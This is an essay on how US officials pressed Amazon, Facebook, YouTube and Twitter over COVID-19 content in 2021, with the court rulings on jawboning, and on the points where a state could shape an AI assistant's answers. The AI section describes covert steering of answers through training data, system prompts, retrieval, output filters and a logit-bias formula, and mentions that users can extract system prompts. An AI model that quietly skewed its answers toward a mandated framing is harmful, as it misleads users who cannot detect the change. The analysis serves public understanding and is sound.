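# Government pressure on COVID-19 information and what it suggests for AI assistants

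## What governments could influence in 2020 and what they can influence in an AI assistant

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments asked, pressed and in some countries ordered online platforms to remove or hide claims about where the virus came from and whether the vaccines were safe. The platforms mostly judged these claims against official guidance, which is what health authorities such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the World Health Organization (WHO) were telling the public at the time. Some of that guidance later proved wrong. Many people now take health questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer in their own words, and governments have begun to send orders and letters to the companies that make them. How well the pandemic record predicts what happens next depends on how similar AI assistants are to those platforms.

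General-purpose AI assistants barely existed before late 2022, so no official could have pressured a company about one in 2020. What could be called AI output during the pandemic was mostly automated removals, rankings and scripted answers.

### From January 2020 to ChatGPT

On 28 January 2020 Facebook, the company now called Meta, adopted a rule for removing harmful health misinformation (Meta, 2022). Two days later the WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, and on 11 March it called COVID-19 a pandemic. YouTube published its own COVID-19 misinformation rule on 20 May (YouTube, 2020) and extended it to vaccines in October (Tubefilter, *YouTube Expands COVID Misinformation Policy To Ban Vaccine Conspiracies*, 2020). US regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made on 8 February 2021 and lifted the ban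 on 26 May; Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed* (2020) records both changes. By mid-2022 Meta was asking whether it should keep removing COVID-19 claims at all, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

Classifiers, programs that sort posts into categories such as "probably breaks the rules", did much of the removing in those years. YouTube's classifiers normally passed suspect videos to human reviewers. On 16 March 2020, with fewer reviewers in its offices, YouTube announced that automated systems would start removing some videos before a person had reviewed them. Michigan Public (2020) reported that Twitter warned at about the same time that its own systems "can sometimes lack the context that our teams bring". YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) reports that the company removed more than twice as many videos in the second quarter of 2020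 as in the first, and reinstated half of the videos whose owners appealed, up from a quarter. These figures cover all of YouTube's rules, including those on extremism and child safety, so they show how error-prone the automation was in general but not how it treated claims about the virus.

Ranking systems determine what a person sees first. On 19 March 2020, YouTube added a shelf of COVID-19 news to its home page, and an algorithm filled it with videos from health authorities and from publishers that YouTube considered authoritative.

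Asking a voice assistant was closer to what people now do with ChatGPT. In March 2020 Apple changed Siri to answer "Do I have coronavirus?" with a questionnaire from the CDC (9to5Mac, *Apple updates Siri with new CDC questionnaire for queries about coronavirus*, 2020). A year later, for *Voice Assistants’ Responses to Questions About the COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023), Sossenheimer, Hong and colleagues collected the replies that 466 smartphone owners, most of them Siri users, got from their assistants. About 90% got a direct answer to "Is the COVID vaccine safe?", and 97% of those answers favoured vaccination. "Should I get the COVID vaccine?" mostly produced a list of websites.

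Health agencies also used chatbots. On 20 March 2020 the WHO announced a WhatsApp service that let users pick from a fixed menu of topics and sent them the WHO's own text (WHO, 2020). The CDC had a bot called Clara, which asked a set series of questions about age, location and symptoms. *Leveraging conversational technology to answer common COVID-19 questions* (McKillop, South and colleagues, 2021) counted 37 institutions with COVID-19 chatbots on IBM's platform between March and August 2020, 24 of them government agencies. The whole purpose of such bots was to repeat official text. But *Chatbots in the fight against the COVID-19 pandemic* (Miner, Laranjo and Kocaballi, 2020) had already raised the issue that matters for their successors, which is that a chatbot gives one answer where a search engine gives a page of results, so its developers "must decide whose voice to amplify".

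### How a misinformation rule worked

Content moderation refers to a platform's decisions to remove, label, demote or leave up what users post. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, but a company with billions of posts needs a definition it can apply quickly. During the pandemic, platforms usually counted a claim as misinformation if it contradicted a health authority. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, a later version that merges several rules, still bans content that contradicts local health authorities or the WHO when it carries a serious risk of harm.

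Meta's procedure is the best documented. Its January 2020 rule applied when a public health emergency was under way and health authorities had told Meta that a claim was false and could contribute to imminent physical harm. Meta undertook not to judge the truth of claims itself, but it chose which claims to ask about. The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its moderation, read samples of Meta's correspondence with health authorities for its *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023). In one exchange, Meta had noticed the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks and asked a health authority whether it was false and whether it could lead people to refuse vaccination. The authority replied that there was no evidence for the claim, mentioned reported cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after vaccination, and concluded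 that unfounded fear of heart attacks could lead to refusal. Meta used replies like this to build a list of about 80 banned claims.

To apply the list, Meta trained classifiers in 19 languages to find likely violations, and its moderators followed guidelines that made exceptions for jokes, personal stories, political opinions and open questions. Between March 2020 and July 2022, the company removed 27 million pieces of content under the rule and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal.

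Posts that the list didn't cover could still go to outside fact-checkers. A post rated "false" got a warning label and was demoted, meaning it was shown to fewer people but not removed. Image-matching software looked for copies of what the fact-checkers had rated. In April 2020, Facebook labeled about 50 million posts based on some 7,500 fact-checking articles, according to its *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020). Meta also demoted some vaccine posts that made no false claim, such as alarmist ones, because health experts had advised that they might discourage vaccination.

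This arrangement let a platform act fast without employing its own epidemiologists. It also meant that a health authority's errors carried over into the platform's list and stayed there until somebody revised it. YouTube warns on its policy page that its rules may lag behind new guidance. In 2021 Meta stopped removing the claim that the virus was man-made, but two years later the Oversight Board found that the company had not asked the health authorities to reassess the 80 claims it was still removing.

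### Persuasion, coercion and jawboning

A government could therefore shape what stayed online by stating a position through its health agency. Officials could also contact the company. Jawboning is when an official informally pressures a private company, without a legal order, to change what it publishes or carries. Volokh (2025), a legal scholar who testified on the subject to a US Senate committee, pointed out that the word covers both persuasion, in which officials only argue or ask, and coercion, in which they threaten government punishment, openly or by implication.

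Two of his examples show how little may separate them in writing. In 1980 a New York City official wrote to department stores asking them not to stock a board game that mocked people on welfare, and called their cooperation "a genuine public service". The official had no enforcement power over the stores, and an appeals court saw nothing unlawful in the letter. About twenty years later, the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about a sign he found intolerant. He said the company earned a lot from its billboards in the borough, and asked it to contact his legal counsel. In that case, the court thought a jury could find an implied threat.

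Neither letter made an explicit threat. This is typical, so the legal test for coercion considers context as well as wording. *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (Lakier, 2026) lists some forms of pressure on speech: appeals to civic duty, public criticism, the withdrawal of valuable benefits, and threatened or actual investigations. Officials can use all of these against an AI company as readily as against a social network, but the two kinds of company can change different things in response.

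### Five points where a state can act on an answer

An AI assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes the usual stages of training: broad training on text mostly from the internet, further training on smaller and more specialised datasets, and then adjustment to fit human preferences and safety requirements. When a user asks a question, the operator (the company that runs the assistant) combines it with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has just fetched. The model then writes a reply word by word. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that the model receives all of this input as a single sequence, in which nothing separates the company's instructions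 from the text of a web page.

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant, "Did the virus come from a laboratory?" The natural-origin hypothesis is that the virus passed to people from animals outside a laboratory. The lab-leak hypothesis is that the virus, whether natural or engineered, escaped from a laboratory. A state that preferred one hypothesis could try to influence the answer at five points. The invented examples below show how an intervention at each point would work.

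The earliest point at which a government can influence an AI assistant is its training data. If nearly every article in the data treats an animal origin of the virus as settled, the model will tend to answer that way. A state could keep certain websites out of the data, supply approved datasets, or publish so much of its own material that developers collect it with everything else. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use the methods of AI safety, notes that simple keyword and domain filters can remove particular facts, while filters that use language models can remove a viewpoint. Manipulating public data can also affect models whose developers don't know about the manipulation. In principle, the removals of 2020 and 2021 already had a small effect of this kind, because developers could not collect posts that platforms had already deleted.

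In post-training, the later stage of training, developers shape how a model answers and what it refuses by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. A regulator who wanted a single answer on whether the virus came from a laboratory could ask for training that penalizes every other answer or teaches the model to decline the question. The model might still contain extensive information about the lab-leak hypothesis that it would not show users.

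Changing an assistant's standing instructions, called the system prompt, is much quicker than retraining it. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) lists product goals, liability and political targets among the factors that shape these instructions. One added line ("On COVID-19, follow current CDC guidance") would affect every user's answer at once. The effect on each answer could be slight. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) argues that prompts can shift which considerations look relevant and how an answer conveys uncertainty, so the assistant might still mention both hypotheses but change which one it calls unlikely. Policymakers have noticed how accessible system prompts are. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) examines a US executive order and an EU code of practice that both deal with system-level instructions. It would be hard to guarantee that a change to the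 prompt stayed secret, because a determined user can often get a model to reveal it.

The methods of 2020 apply most directly to retrieval, where the assistant fetches web pages or documents when a user asks a question and answers from them. An operator that ranks official health pages first is doing roughly what YouTube did with its news shelf. The answer about the laboratory then depends on what the official page contains that day, and a government can change the answer by editing its own website. This isn't jawboning in any ordinary sense, because the government doesn't need to contact the company.

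Finally, a filter can check the finished answer. This is the 2020 classifier again, pointed at the assistant's text instead of a user's post. It could block any reply that mentions a laboratory in Wuhan and put a stock sentence in its place. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) works out a subtler relative of the filter, which intervenes while the model is still producing the answer. A model gives each candidate next word a score, and the operator could add a second score to it. In simplified notation:

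$$z' = z + \lambda s_G$$

Here $z$ is the model's own score for a word, $s_G$ measures how well the word fits the framing $G$ that the state wants, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the operator favors that framing. The operator doesn't change the model itself, which can behave normally on unrelated topics. The paper presents the state mandate as hypothetical, not as a description of any working product.

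How far a restriction spreads depends on which of the five points a state uses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, observe that restrictions in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are present in every copy of the model, including copies used in other countries and other companies' products. A restriction in the serving software affects only the provider's own service. Training data and post-training shape the weights, while instructions, retrieval and filters belong to the serving software.

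An assistant free of government influence would not necessarily give a neutral answer. In a comment to the US Federal Trade Commission, the digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued that developers make subjective choices at every stage, so there is no "unaltered" model to go back to. That seems right, and it makes state influence harder to detect because there is no unaltered version to compare a suspect answer with.

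### A removed post and a changed answer

When YouTube removes a video, it emails the person who uploaded it. Facebook let users object to a removal, and from 2020 it notified people who had liked or commented on a COVID-19 post that it later took down. Someone whose post is removed knows what it contained, can show it to a journalist or a judge, and can often publish it somewhere else. Demotion was already harder to detect. Its effect depended on what else was in each person's feed, and Meta could not express it as a fixed loss of views, so an author would have had trouble telling a demoted post from one that few people found interesting.

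An assistant's answer has no outside author who would notice if it were changed. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who receives a refusal sees it. They add that a restriction on a model applies to requests rather than to a fixed stock of posts, so it covers every new phrasing of a question, as well as tasks like drafting and translating that platform moderation never affected. A user who receives a refusal at least knows that something is missing. But if an assistant used to call a laboratory origin "possible" and now calls it "unlikely", a user asking for the first time has no earlier answer to compare and usually no second answer to check it against.

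It was already hard in 2021 to find out what voice assistants were telling people about vaccines. Sossenheimer and colleagues had to recruit members of the public to question Siri and its rivals and send in screenshots, and they could use 466 of the 1,362 responses. Today's assistants are easier to test in one respect, because a researcher can ask them a fixed set of questions every week and keep the replies. But this only reveals a change if the researcher started before it happened.

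## Documents and testimony: how US officials pressed the platforms

The pressure of 2021 is unusually well documented because employees at the platforms kept writing to one another about it. In 2023 the US House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, began demanding their messages by subpoena. Meta held some back until the committee threatened its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with contempt of Congress. The committee even prepared a contempt report, which accused him of "willfully" refusing to comply in full.

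Most of what follows comes from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by Representative Jim Jordan's staff with more than 600 pages of exhibits. Readers can use the exhibits to check quotations against the original emails, but staff chose those emails from tens of thousands of documents and put their conclusion, that officials "coerced Big Tech", in the subtitle. The timing was also political. Jordan held a hearing on the day of publication, six months before a presidential election, and asked what the administration would "try to censor now", as *Jordan uses a tech hearing to go after Biden as 2024 ‘censor’* (2024) reports.

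### Amazon's vaccine books, 2 to 9 March 2021

Amazon's case is the simplest, since it was over in a week. On the morning of 2 March 2021, Andy Slavitt, a senior White House adviser on the COVID-19 response, emailed Amazon's vice president of public policy to ask whom he could talk to about the "high levels of propaganda and misinformation and disinformation" in the store. The vice president offered a briefing and said Amazon was applying its existing policies consistently. Slavitt had searched for vaccine books himself and found the results "concerning". One of Slavitt's colleagues sent a screenshot and said he saw no CDC warning on it. Slavitt added that a warning alone "wouldn't be a great solution". In the emails the House Judiciary Committee quotes, he never asked Amazon to remove a book.

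Within hours, Amazon employees had ruled out a "manual intervention" that day because it would be "too visible". Instead they added search terms that would direct customers to the CDC's website. On 3 March the head of the books team approved a "Do Not Promote" tag, meant to make anti-vaccination books less prominent. The next day an employee explained the hurry: "the impetus for this request is criticism from the Biden Administration". The new tag wasn't ready, so employees got permission to use the tag for extremist material. By the time Amazon met White House officials on 9 March, the policy was in force and Amazon had flagged 43 products. Amazon still didn't know what the officials wanted, and its talking points for the meeting included the question "Is the Admin asking us to remove books".

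The email gave the reason for the decision while people were still making it, which is about as strong as evidence of cause gets. But Amazon's vice president later told the committee that the company had already been considering the policy for about a month, that the books team favored it, and that his own team had asked for a faster decision. The criticism clearly brought the decision forward, but it's much less clear that it changed what Amazon decided.

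Amazon worried about being "too visible" partly because the press had recently criticized it for removing a book. An AI assistant's answers have no outside author to complain, so its maker has less reason for such caution.

### Facebook and vaccine posts, February to April 2021

Facebook's exchanges with the White House lasted for months. Rob Flaherty, the White House's digital director, mostly asked for data on how much Facebook was removing and what misinformation "might be falling outside of your removal policies". At a briefing on 1 March, Facebook employees said the company was in a "lockdown" on COVID-19 misinformation, its term for a period of concentrated work on one problem, but could not say how far along the work was. Slavitt took this as stonewalling. The next day a Facebook employee passed on word that senior White House officials were "running out of patience with us".

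Two weeks later, after a critical article in the Washington Post, Flaherty sent Facebook an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball". Slavitt added, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Slavitt's remark is the closest to a threat in the Facebook emails that the House Judiciary Committee quotes. He didn't name a penalty, though a company with other business before the government could imagine possible penalties.

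On 21 March, two months into the administration, Facebook told the White House that it would limit the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but contained no misinformation it could act on. Facebook described these posts as "often-true content".

In mid-April Slavitt and Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, argued about a video. On 13 April federal health agencies recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and Clegg wrote to Slavitt the same day, offering to "amplify any messaging you want us to project". That evening the television host Tucker Carlson released a video questioning whether COVID-19 vaccines worked. Slavitt complained that it was "Number one on Facebook". Clegg answered that it probably ranked somewhere in the top 100 vaccine posts and that it broke no rule. Facebook had changed what users could say within about a day of the government's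 announcement. Clegg explained that it now allowed claims that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused blood clots, but still removed categorical claims that vaccines were unsafe.

Facebook left the video up with a label, stopped recommending it and demoted it. Flaherty asked how the video did not break the rules, and wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection", a reference to the attack on the US Capitol that January. A Facebook employee privately called this "harassment". A week later, Facebook explained that it had applied a "50% demotion" for seven days while the video waited for a fact-checker, and would keep demoting it even though no fact-checker had rated it.

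A joke about the vaccines caused a bigger dispute. On 16 April Clegg sent Slavitt data on the most popular vaccine posts of the previous week. A meme with a picture of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio that compared the vaccines to asbestos ranked third. On an hour-long call two days later Slavitt was, in Clegg's words, "outraged – not too strong a word" that Facebook had not removed it. Clegg objected that removal would be "a significant incursion into traditional boundaries of free expression". Slavitt replied that the meme undermined confidence in the vaccines among the people the administration was trying to reach.

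The meme stayed up. But by the end of April, employees had drafted a memo to Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, about "continued pressure" from the White House and others. They thought Facebook shouldn't remove the meme, because it was satirical "and arguably true", but should have demoted it. The complaint about the meme also led them to review how Facebook treated vaccine-discouraging posts in general, and they set out three options: the 25% demotion already planned, a demotion of 50% or more, or removal.

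### "Killing people": July and August 2021

On 15 July 2021 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy, whose office advises the American public on health, published an advisory on health misinformation. At a briefing with Murthy the same day, the White House press secretary criticized Facebook and listed four steps it should take. She also cited a claim by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, that twelve people produced 65% of anti-vaccine misinformation on social media. The next day President Biden told a reporter that companies like Facebook were "killing people".

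Facebook's leaders were furious. In private messages that the House Judiciary Committee obtained, Sandberg accused the White House of "scapegoating" the company for missed vaccination targets. The leaders also complained that the Surgeon General's office had been telling Facebook in private that it was doing a "decent job". Facebook disputed the figure too, announcing in August that the twelve accounted for only about 0.05% of views of vaccine content. But the campaign group had estimated shares of *anti-vaccine* content, while Facebook counted views of everything about vaccines, including news reports and CDC posts. Facebook's stronger objection was that the campaign group had never explained how it chose the 30 Facebook groups in its sample.

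On 21 July employees wrote Clegg a memo on the gap between what Facebook removed and what it thought the White House wanted removed. It contains the now-famous line "The Surgeon General wants us to remove true information about side effects." This was an interpretation. Four days earlier, employees had read the advisory's definition of misinformation as covering people who truthfully described rare side effects. Other parts of the memo are openly guesswork. The White House had "previously indicated" that it wanted jokes about side effects removed, so employees expected it to want jokes about vaccine hesitancy removed too. They did not know whether it wanted personal opinions about mandates removed. The memo is therefore good evidence of what Facebook believed officials wanted, but only indirect evidence of what they had asked for.

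Facebook's content policy team advised against closing the gap. Clegg agreed, and told Sandberg he couldn't see Zuckerberg accepting such removals "in a million years". But a day later he was worried about the consequences of standing firm. He wrote that the company's current course was "a recipe for protracted and increasing acrimony", which was a bad place to be "given the bigger fish we have to fry" with the administration. Committee staff, citing their later interview with Clegg, say the rules on "data flows" were one of the issues he meant.

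On 2 August a Facebook employee asked colleagues for ways to be more aggressive, citing "the continued criticism of our approach from the US administration". Facebook met Murthy on 6 August. His office asked for an update within two weeks on new steps, and Clegg sent one on 20 August. The changes under discussion that month were mostly about the twelve people. Employees recommended showing links to their websites to fewer users, but advised against blocking the sites outright because much of what the twelve published had nothing to do with COVID-19 or vaccines.

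The evidence that pressure changed policy is strong in this case. An employee cited pressure as the reason at the time, and only twelve days earlier Facebook's own specialists had recommended against going further. The evidence of a threat is much weaker. No official mentioned data rules, or any other business Facebook had with the government, in the quoted messages. Clegg made that connection himself. A company that needs a government's goodwill in one area has a reason to please it in others, even if no official says so. The courts considered separately whether that kind of pressure counts as coercion.

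### What Facebook's "man-made" rule banned, and why

Facebook had made an earlier and less well-judged change on 8 February 2021, less than three weeks after Biden took office, when it added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to its list of forbidden claims. According to Rosen, then the company's vice president for integrity, Facebook did this after consulting the WHO and other health organizations. Facebook could remove pages and accounts that repeatedly shared claims on the list.

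The rule's wording is narrower than people usually remember. Read literally, it banned only the version of the lab-leak hypothesis in which scientists created or engineered the virus. It allowed the version in which researchers collected the virus from a bat and one of them was accidentally infected, because nobody would have manufactured that virus.

News reports blurred the difference between claims that the virus was man-made and claims that it escaped from a lab. WTTW News' *Facebook Won’t Remove Posts Claiming COVID-19 is Human-Made* said Facebook had prohibited the claim that the virus "was created in a Chinese lab", which is fairly close to the rule's text. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021) described a ban on suggesting that it "emerged from a laboratory", which is not close to the text. People at Facebook were just as imprecise. An internal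 email of June 2021 called the banned claim the "Wuhan lab leak theory", and Zuckerberg used much the same phrase in a message that July. This may have been shorthand, or moderators may have applied the rule more widely than its text. The published emails include nothing on how moderators handled posts about an accidental escape.

Two internal explanations of the ban survive, both written months afterwards. In early June, an employee told Zuckerberg that Facebook had acted "in response to public pressure and tense conversations with the new Administration". In July, Clegg asked his team why Facebook had removed the claim. An employee replied that Facebook had been "under pressure from the administration and others to do more", that the ban was "part of the 'more' package", and that Facebook "shouldn't have done it".

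Both explanations blame the administration and somebody else. The House Judiciary Committee gives this too little weight. Its main account of the June email quotes the "tense conversations" but leaves the "public pressure" to a footnote. The committee's staff also quote no message in which an official asked Facebook to ban claims about the virus's origin. In a heading, they say that Facebook acted "preemptively", and the first White House meeting they describe took place on 23 February, two weeks after the ban. Facebook had been in touch with Biden's campaign and transition team before that, so tense conversations could have taken place earlier, but the staff don't show what was said.

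Most likely, officials and others asked Facebook to do more about misinformation in general, and Facebook chose this claim itself. If so, the case is more worrying than a direct order would have been, because officials who ask for "more" don't control which claims the company targets and may never learn that it targeted one they hadn't considered.

On 26 May 2021 Facebook lifted the ban. Rosen cited "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the virus and advice from public health experts. Biden had just ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate, and Fortune (2021) noted that 18 scientists had recently called for a deeper inquiry. Facebook's internal explanation was similar, that debate had revived and the issue was "no longer settled". Committee staff say Facebook lifted the ban because it had realised the White House cared more about vaccines, but they quote nothing that supports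 this.

The June email called the episode "ultimately a bad outcome" and proposed demoting and labeling claims that fact-checkers had repeatedly rated false, instead of removing them. Zuckerberg replied that when the company compromises its standards under pressure "from an administration in either direction, we'll often regret it later". Facebook continued to demote posts calling the virus man-made until at least January 2022.

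### YouTube and Twitter

Flaherty approached YouTube on 12 April 2021. After a meeting on 21 April, he wrote that concern about vaccine hesitancy reached "the highest (and I mean highest) levels" of the White House. He was especially interested in borderline content, YouTube's term for videos that come close to breaking a rule without doing so. One employee summed up his interest as "what we're seeing that is NOT coming down". The House Judiciary Committee also quotes an internal request for YouTube's product team to brief the White House, because the company hoped to "work closely" with the administration "on multiple policy fronts". Clegg reasoned similarly about Facebook's other policy priorities three months later.

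In September, YouTube was finishing a rule against content that could mislead people about vaccine safety and effectiveness. On the 21st it offered Flaherty a preview and invited his feedback. On the 29th he replied that the proposal "at first blush, seems like a great step". Committee staff treat this exchange as the end of a successful pressure campaign. But the only feedback they quote is praise, and by their own account Flaherty gave it after YouTube announced the rule. YouTube clearly wanted the White House to like the rule, but there is no sign that Flaherty changed it.

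Twitter received the most direct request in the collection. On the third day of the administration, the White House emailed Twitter asking it to have a tweet by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a prominent critic of vaccines, "removed ASAP" and to watch for similar ones. Staff took the email from a lawsuit and do not report how Twitter responded.

The CDC plays a minor role in these documents. YouTube worked with CDC and White House staff that autumn on information about vaccines for young children, and Amazon directed customers to the CDC's website. The agency influenced platforms more through the guidance they based their rules on.

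### Requests that the companies turned down

Facebook and YouTube refused a fair amount of what US officials wanted. The table lists the clearest cases in the House Judiciary Committee's documents, including some in which officials complained about a post without quite asking for its removal.

| Date (2021) | What officials wanted or complained about | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| March to July | Figures on how many people saw vaccine misinformation on Facebook | Facebook shared some data, but in late July Clegg described its course as "not shifting" on what it provided |
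| April | Tucker Carlson's video | Facebook left it up with a label, stopped recommending it and demoted it |
| April | The asbestos meme | Facebook left it up and considered heavier demotion for similar posts |
| July | Jokes, negative opinions and true accounts of side effects, as Facebook understood the White House's wishes | Facebook's policy team and Clegg advised against removing them |
| July | Bans on the twelve people's accounts, and removal of all links to their websites | Facebook had removed at least one account linked to eleven of them, but did not block the websites |
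| July | YouTube's recommendation of videos that included a senator's questions at a hearing and a debate with Kennedy | YouTube replied that the videos broke no rule |

These cases are evidence against the claim that the White House simply controlled the platforms. But the word "refused" can mislead, because Facebook often demoted posts it declined to remove. In January 2022 it was still demoting humorous posts that discouraged vaccination, and the people who wrote those posts had no good way of finding out.

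### What the record contains for 2020

Similar requests from the first ten months of the pandemic, when Donald Trump was president, would be an obvious comparison, but the House papers contain almost none. Jordan's staff begin their account with the Biden transition. The Democrats on the committee had good reason to produce a Trump-era request about COVID-19, but their October 2025 letter to YouTube quotes none. The hearing record of the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2025) comes closest. It lists a magazine article about the Trump White House demanding that Twitter delete a tweet by the model Chrissy Teigen, but that tweet was not about COVID-19.

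This is weak evidence that no such requests existed. Committees find what they look for, and this one was investigating Biden.

The 2020 record does show that platforms had motives of their own. A YouTube executive confirmed to the committee that the company began removing COVID-19 videos in early February 2020 and had taken down roughly 200,000 by that October, when it first extended its rule to vaccines. Senator Eric Schmitt, who had sued the Biden administration over its contacts with platforms when he was Missouri's attorney general, accepted part of this. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Shut Your App* (2026), the record of an October 2025 hearing, he cited Google's treatment of COVID-19 sceptics as one example of "pre-Biden censorship" and said that big technology companies had been censoring long before any president pressured them. If so, some of the tightening in 2021 would probably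 have happened under any administration.

### The companies' later letters

In a written statement for a House hearing in March 2021, Facebook (2021) said that it applied its own policies and made "independent decisions" about moderation. It did not mention its ongoing, tense argument with the White House. In a letter to Jordan dated 26 August 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured our teams for months to censor" some posts about COVID-19, even jokes, and had been openly frustrated when Facebook disagreed (Meta, 2024). He also wrote that "it was our decision whether or not to take content down". AP quoted his regret that the company had not been "more outspoken".

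Zuckerberg's letter is consistent with the 2021 emails but adds little to them. He wrote it three years later, ten weeks before an election, to the chairman of a committee that had threatened to hold him in contempt, so the emails are better evidence of the pressure. He had no obvious reason, though, to invent the concession that Facebook made its own decisions.

Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, sent its own letter on 23 September 2025. The letter followed a subpoena Jordan issued in March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech*. Reason (2025) quoted Alphabet's lawyer as writing that Biden officials "conducted repeated and sustained outreach" and pressed the company about COVID-19 content "that did not violate" its policies. In the same letter, Alphabet maintained that it "continued to develop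 and enforce its policies independently" and called the pressure "unacceptable and wrong". First Liberty (2026), a legal group that campaigns for religious liberty, noted that Alphabet also invited back creators whose channels YouTube had closed for repeatedly breaking its rules on COVID-19 and elections.

People have quoted the letter's admission that officials asked far more than its denial that asking worked. Jordan treated the letter as an admission of censorship. The denial is convenient for Alphabet, because the company can condemn the pressure without admitting that it gave in. The September 2021 preview casts some doubt on that denial, since YouTube was then inviting the White House's comments on a rule it hadn't finished.

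Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the committee, told YouTube's chief executive on 30 October that the letter "reads like a coerced confession" (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2025). The committee had interviewed 20 Alphabet employees, for whom lying would have been a crime, and Raskin said none of them had described coercion or undue pressure. A senior executive from the team that sets YouTube's rules had "no recollection" of changing the vaccine policy in late 2021 because of the administration. A vice president could not recall any official threatening the company.

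The two accounts conflict less than Raskin suggests. Alphabet wrote that officials had *pressed* it, while many of the questions Raskin quotes were about coercion and threats, and an official can press hard without either. But one vice president could not recall any official pressuring the team to do its job in a particular way, and a public health executive did not remember feeling pressured. Those answers are harder to reconcile with the 2021 emails, in which YouTube employees worried about the White House's interest "potentially spiraling out of control".

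The witnesses' jobs may be part of the explanation. YouTube's public policy staff dealt with Flaherty, but most of the witnesses in Raskin's letter worked on products, rules or health partnerships. Raskin quotes one government affairs manager, but only on the date of a policy update. Several of the denials were also answers of "not that I can recall" about events four years earlier.

Raskin's theory was that Alphabet had written the letter to please President Trump. Within days of the letter, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his account. Raskin asked for any record of promises or threats behind the letter but had none to show, so he was inferring cause from timing, as Jordan's staff often do about events in 2021.

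He was right, though, that Alphabet had reasons to keep Jordan happy. In late September 2024 YouTube removed an interview with an FBI whistleblower who had just testified to Jordan's subcommittee. The House Judiciary Committee (2024) wrote to Google's chief executive to ask whether YouTube would restore the video and, if not, why, and reminded him that its subpoena was still in force. Lawfare reported that after the 2025 letter Jordan boasted that YouTube had promised never to use fact-checkers. Jordan was using his position to press a company about what it carried, which is jawboning by the same definition, and he had a subpoena, which Slavitt did not when he complained about a meme. The 2021 emails are therefore more trustworthy than anything the companies have since told a committee, because the people who sent them were not writing for one.

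## Court rulings and settlements: when pressure becomes unlawful

US officials can put a good deal of pressure on a company without breaking the law. The First Amendment bars the government from suppressing speech, but officials can express views too, so they may try to persuade a platform as long as they don't coerce it. The pandemic led to a court case about the difference between persuasion and coercion, with a record of more than 26,000 pages. The Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2024 without deciding whether the officials had broken the law.

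### From crime comics to the gun lobby

The rule against threats began with a panic about teenage crime in the 1950s. Lakier recounts that many Americans blamed the crime on lurid magazines, comics and films, which the First Amendment made hard to ban. Police officers, prosecutors and state commissions therefore sent booksellers lists of titles they considered unfit to sell. Booksellers almost always complied, even though the officials rarely expected to prosecute anyone. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered one of these commissions, in Rhode Island, which had no power to punish anyone. The Court still ruled against it because the distributor who received its notices had "reasonably understood" them as threats and so had not complied voluntarily.

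The Supreme Court took no other case of this kind for six decades, until *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo regulated insurers and banks in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights lobby, offered its members insurance from companies she regulated, and some of the policies broke state law. The NRA alleged that soon after a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018, Vullo told the insurer Lloyd's of London that her department would be "less interested" in its other violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

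All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unconstitutional. Under their test, a plaintiff has to describe conduct that "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" intended to punish or suppress speech. It made no difference whether Lloyd's saw the offer as a threat or an inducement. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court assumed that the NRA's account was accurate.

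Appeals courts usually look at four factors to decide whether a message conveys a threat: the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, suggested that the last factor matters most, according to Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship*. Justice Neil Gorsuch warned in a separate opinion that the factors are only "guideposts", SCOTUSblog reported. His warning was fair, since the Second Circuit had used them to clear Vullo in a decision the Supreme Court set aside. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, used the same four factors to find that the Biden White House had probably coerced the platforms, as the Free Speech Center's *Murthy v. Missouri* recounts.

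### One email and the four factors

Justices on both sides of *Murthy v. Missouri* quoted Slavitt's March 2021 email to Facebook about "considering our options". Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2024), writing for the majority, gave it as an example of the officials' more aggressive messages. Justice Samuel Alito (2024), dissenting, counted it among three "thinly veiled threats".

Slavitt accused Facebook of being less straightforward than other platforms and said the White House did not believe the company was trying to solve its misinformation problem.

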